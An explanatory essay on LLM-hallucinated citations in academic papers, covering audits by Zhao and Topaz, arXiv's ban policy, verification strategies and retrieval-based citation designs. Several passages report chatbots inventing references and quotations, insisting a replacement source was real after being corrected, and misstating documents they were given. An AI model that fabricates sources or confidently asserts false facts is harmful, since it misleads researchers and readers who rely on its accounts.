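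Boyce was most irked that the answers never began with a warning that they might be wrong. He had asked about the Mundurukú people of the Amazon, who seem to place numbers on a logarithmic scale, and ChatGPT gave the midpoint between 1 and 9 as 5. On a logarithmic scale it is 3, because 3 is three times 1 and 9 is three times 3. ChatGPT apologized once he supplied the right answer, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know it.

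### How many false references reach print

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone, spread thinly across many papers. Dispatches from Turtle Island reproduces their abstract in *How Common Are Hallucinated Citations In Academic Papers?* (2026).

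They did not arrive at this number by proving 146,932 references false one at a time. A reference can fail to match any database because the work is a newspaper article, or appeared in a journal that the databases don't cover, or because somebody mistyped the title. Such failures were common before LLMs. Zhao and colleagues therefore tracked the share of unmatched references over time and compared it with the share before LLMs came into use. In simplified form,

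estimated hallucinations = number of references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before)

As an invented example, suppose 2% of references went unmatched before LLMs, and 2.5% of 10 million references go unmatched in a later year. The estimate is 10,000,000 × 0.005, or 50,000 hallucinated references, although nobody can tell which of the 250,000 unmatched references they are.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and the subtraction helps to make it so. It assumes that ordinary mistakes are as common as ever. If software has reduced typing errors, the subtraction removes some hallucinated references as though they were ordinary mistakes. The estimate also misses real papers cited for things they don't say, because those references match. The method could overestimate hallucinated references if authors began, for unrelated reasons, to cite more web pages and reports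 that databases don't list. But that change would have to coincide with the spread of LLMs, and a sharp rise across four different collections makes it an unlikely explanation for most of the increase.

A stricter audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references. They looked for individual fabrications in articles indexed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. In a letter to *The Lancet*, quoted by Leiter Reports (2026), they reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they used AI to distinguish fabrications from differences of format, such as an informally shortened title.

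Zhao and colleagues' figure for one year is about 36 times Topaz and colleagues' total, but the two need not conflict. Zhao's is a statistical estimate that covers preprints in many fields, while Topaz's counts only references that investigators could identify as fabricated in a biomedical index. Both rise steeply. Among the papers Topaz and colleagues examined, one in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

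The problem may be worse in computer science. Nature (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three conferences, in which 2.6% of the 2025 papers had at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from about 0.3% the year before. Some of these citations may turn out to be clumsy versions of real references.

These audits count the errors that authors, reviewers and editors let through, and none of them gives an error rate for a particular model. The totals could rise even while models improve, because more people use them to write papers.

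### Whether one false reference matters

When such references turned up in papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, the conference's board said the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on the group blog that the statistician Andrew Gelman runs, responded that if references don't have to lead to real research, "then what are we even doing?" The blogger took the board's position to mean tolerating some fictional evidence as long as it got in by honest mistake.

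A story in the same post complicates the argument. A friend of the blogger's, hurrying to meet a deadline, gave an LLM the full and correct references for a paper and asked it only to fix the formatting. After submitting, the friend found that the LLM had added a paper that didn't exist, listing the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers. The false reference presumably didn't make the research any worse. The board was right on the narrow question, because an extra bibliography entry can't change the result of an experiment. But if an argument depends on an earlier result, and the reference for that result is false, the argument loses its support. Someone has to check which kind of case it is, and readers have less time and information for that than the authors had.

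The preprint server arXiv has taken a harder line. Gruber (2026) quotes an announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, that authors are responsible for whatever an LLM puts into their papers. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check the output, the penalty starts with a one-year ban. Dietterich's reason was that "we can't trust anything in the paper". This policy treats a false reference as a sign of how the authors worked. The sign is useful because an invented paper is one of the few traces of LLM use that an outsider can check, especially if Liberman was right in 2023 that reliable detection of machine-written text is unlikely.

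It is still an imperfect sign, because the friend with the deadline, who had checked the references before the last step, might get the same ban as someone who had read nothing in the bibliography. Leiter Reports goes further and suggests a ten-year ban for science journals, arguing that false citations in medicine might get people killed. Journals would need a way to tell those two authors apart before imposing a penalty of that size.

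### Avoiding chatbots or checking them

One response is not to use chatbots for facts at all. *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (March 2023) argued that ChatGPT was "not a valid source of academic content or references" and was "unreliable all the way down". Its examples included invented book reviews. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had already banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022. According to the policy, which a reader quoted under "Alexa down, ChatGPT up?", too many of the answers were wrong, yet they looked good and took almost no effort to produce. Moderators couldn't check answers as fast as users could paste them.

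Liberman's words don't put him in this camp. *AI links June 2025* (2025) quotes a 2025 post in which he placed himself "generally" among those who see current LLMs as "stochastic parrots", a common label for systems that recombine language without understanding it. But that is a view about what the models are, and he immediately mentioned the many anecdotes that point the other way. The GPT-5 post calls the model "impressively good at some things". He tends to test systems on questions whose answers he knows and to report successes along with failures. Using a chatbot and checking its references would be consistent with this, but he has not laid down a rule for scholars.

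Checking every source is the obvious middle course, but people find it hard to do consistently. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, tested this in the early days of ChatGPT with a homework assignment in which students wrote essays with the help of chatbots and web search. Although the class had discussed hallucinations at length beforehand, many of the essays were full of misinformation that the students should have checked.

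Better models may make false references harder to catch. Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 still hallucinated, though significantly less than earlier models. Zhao and colleagues' papers averaged about 44 references each. If a model gets 99% of its references right, and the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 44 has no errors is 0.99⁴⁴, or about 64%. More than a third of such lists would contain at least one false reference. But a person checking them would go through about a hundred good references for each bad one, and most people would stop long before that.

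The average also doesn't show where the errors are. In *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump*, deBoer reports that he could easily get GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent sources by asking for quotations or citations on very specific questions. When he pointed out an invention, the chatbot would apologize and insist that the next source was real. His examples are informal and he was trying to provoke failures, but scholars also ask narrow questions. A sensible checker would start with the references that seem to fit the argument most precisely.

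Quotations need a separate check, because a real speaker and a real occasion don't guarantee the words. Willison quotes a *New York Times* note about an AI summary that had appeared in print as a real quotation. Chatbots can also fail to trace a genuine quotation. The historian Jon Wiener had saved a passage about political organizing in Minnesota without noting who said it. He asked several chatbots and found them fallible as late as April 2026 (Wiener 2026, *Adventures With AI*). A single quotation can't establish an error rate, but this case suggests treating a chatbot's attribution as a lead to follow up.

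### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them, could remove much of this work. Giving a model a search tool is not enough, since it can still garble a title while copying it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design that prevents this. The software retrieves documents from a database, and the model writes an answer, citing each source only by an identification number. Ordinary code then checks that each number belongs to a retrieved document and exists in the database, and replaces the numbers with complete references from the database.

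The model never writes an author, a title or a year, so it can't invent one. Tay concludes that the design virtually eliminates references to nonexistent works. But this depends on the accuracy of the database. Google Scholar's 2009 record listing Embuggerance and Feisty as authors would have passed every step, because the record existed and only the authors were fictitious. An invented paper could also pass if an index had picked it up from the bibliography of a published article.

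Retrieval can also fail because the chatbot doesn't find the right page. Richard Hershberger, a baseball historian who comments on Language Log, tests chatbots by asking for a biography of Tom Miller, an obscure professional player of the 1870s. Hershberger wrote the only account on the web that goes beyond Miller's bare statistics, so a chatbot has to find that page and summarize it. In August 2025 ChatGPT couldn't find it and made things up. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, generally found the page but summarized it oddly. Anthropic's Claude summarized it accurately and picked out the interesting parts.

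Hershberger also asked for the pitcher Bobby Mathews's 1886 earned run average, which anyone can look up in a table. ChatGPT answered that Mathews had not played that year. Perplexity gave the correct figure, 3.96, but it also gave a figure for 1878, when Mathews didn't play for a major league team. Claude replied that it couldn't work out the 1886 figure and pointed to the page that had it. For a scholar, that is less useful than the correct figure but much better than a confident number for a season Mathews didn't play. These were a few questions on one day, and the products have changed since, but anyone with a specialty can repeat the test on a subject where they know more than the web offers.

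A model may misreport a document even when given the right one, and Tay's design cannot prevent this. Language Log's *AI triumphs… and also fails*, from October 2024 and again probably by Liberman, describes a trial of NotebookLM, a Google system that answers questions about documents the user supplies. The blogger gave it one of his own posts, about the sign "Dogs must be carried". The sign can mean that anyone with a dog must carry it, or that everyone must carry a dog, and the post's main point was how stress on different words affects the choice between these readings. NotebookLM's written summary was acceptable but left that point out. It also generated a podcast in which two artificial voices explained the ambiguity well, then went "completely off the rails" on the stress, pronouncing "dogs" with an extra syllable.

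A reader added the example of Henry Farrell, a political scientist who had tried NotebookLM on his newsletter. Farrell had argued that replacing sanctions with tariffs would be a disaster, and the podcast NotebookLM generated presented this as an argument for doing so. He noticed that the mistakes all replaced whatever was surprising in his posts with what people usually say. If that is typical, retrieval is least reliable for the parts of a source that a scholar has most reason to cite. Farrell and the Language Log blogger caught the errors because they had written the originals, which anyone else would have had to read to catch them.
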